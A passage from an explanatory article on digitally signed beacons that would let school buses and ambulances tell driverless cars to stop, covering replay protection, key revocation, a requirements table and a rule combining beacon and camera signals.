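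A signature proves who issued the emblem, but not that the issuer uses it honestly. A real hospital can shelter fighters behind a genuine emblem. A signature also does not stop an attacker who wants to hit the hospital, and a reliable list of hospitals may even help that attacker.

### What a digital beacon would change

Buses and ambulances could carry a civilian equivalent. When a school bus driver extends the stop arm, a transmitter would send a short, digitally signed message with the bus's position, the time and the state of its signals. Nearby cars would check the signature and stop. An ambulance could send a similar message when its siren is on.

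The time and position in a message matter as much as the signature, because somebody could record a genuine message outside a school and replay it beside a motorway to stop the traffic. A car can reject the copy if its timestamp is more than a second or two old or its stated position is miles away. The authorities would also need a way to cancel the keys of stolen transmitters.

On East Oltorf Street, a beacon would have given the car the information it needed without the agent in Michigan. In Atlanta, the beacon's signal could have passed through the body of the bus and alerted the car to the stop arm. It would also reach a car whose camera cannot cope with flashing emergency lights. But it would not have prevented the incidents that led to the December 2025 recall, because those cars had already recognised the signals and a competing rule made them move off.

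| Requirement | What a beacon would add | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Public meaning | One standard message for "stop and stay stopped" | State laws that differ, for example on divided roads |
| Visibility | A signal that works in glare, in darkness and behind obstacles | Buses with no transmitter or a broken one |
| Accurate use | A message tied to the switch that moves the stop arm | A driver who forgets the arm or leaves it out |
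| Same reading by all | The same message for every make of driverless car | Human drivers who see the stop arm and drive past |
| Resistance to faking | Proof of which transmitter sent the message | Stolen transmitters, and misuse by their rightful owners |

The greatest danger would come from cars that took the absence of a beacon signal to mean they could pass. If 10% of buses had no working transmitter, a car that relied on beacons alone would pass every one of them. The car should therefore stop if either the beacon or its cameras indicate that the bus's signals are active. Once stopped, it should wait until both indicate that the signals are off. If there is no beacon, it should wait until the cameras show this with high confidence.

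Police officers and road workers could carry beacons too, but a passer-by who steps into the road to warn drivers about a crash will not have one. Cars will still have to respond when that person waves both arms, because the warning is probably right even though the person has no official authority.
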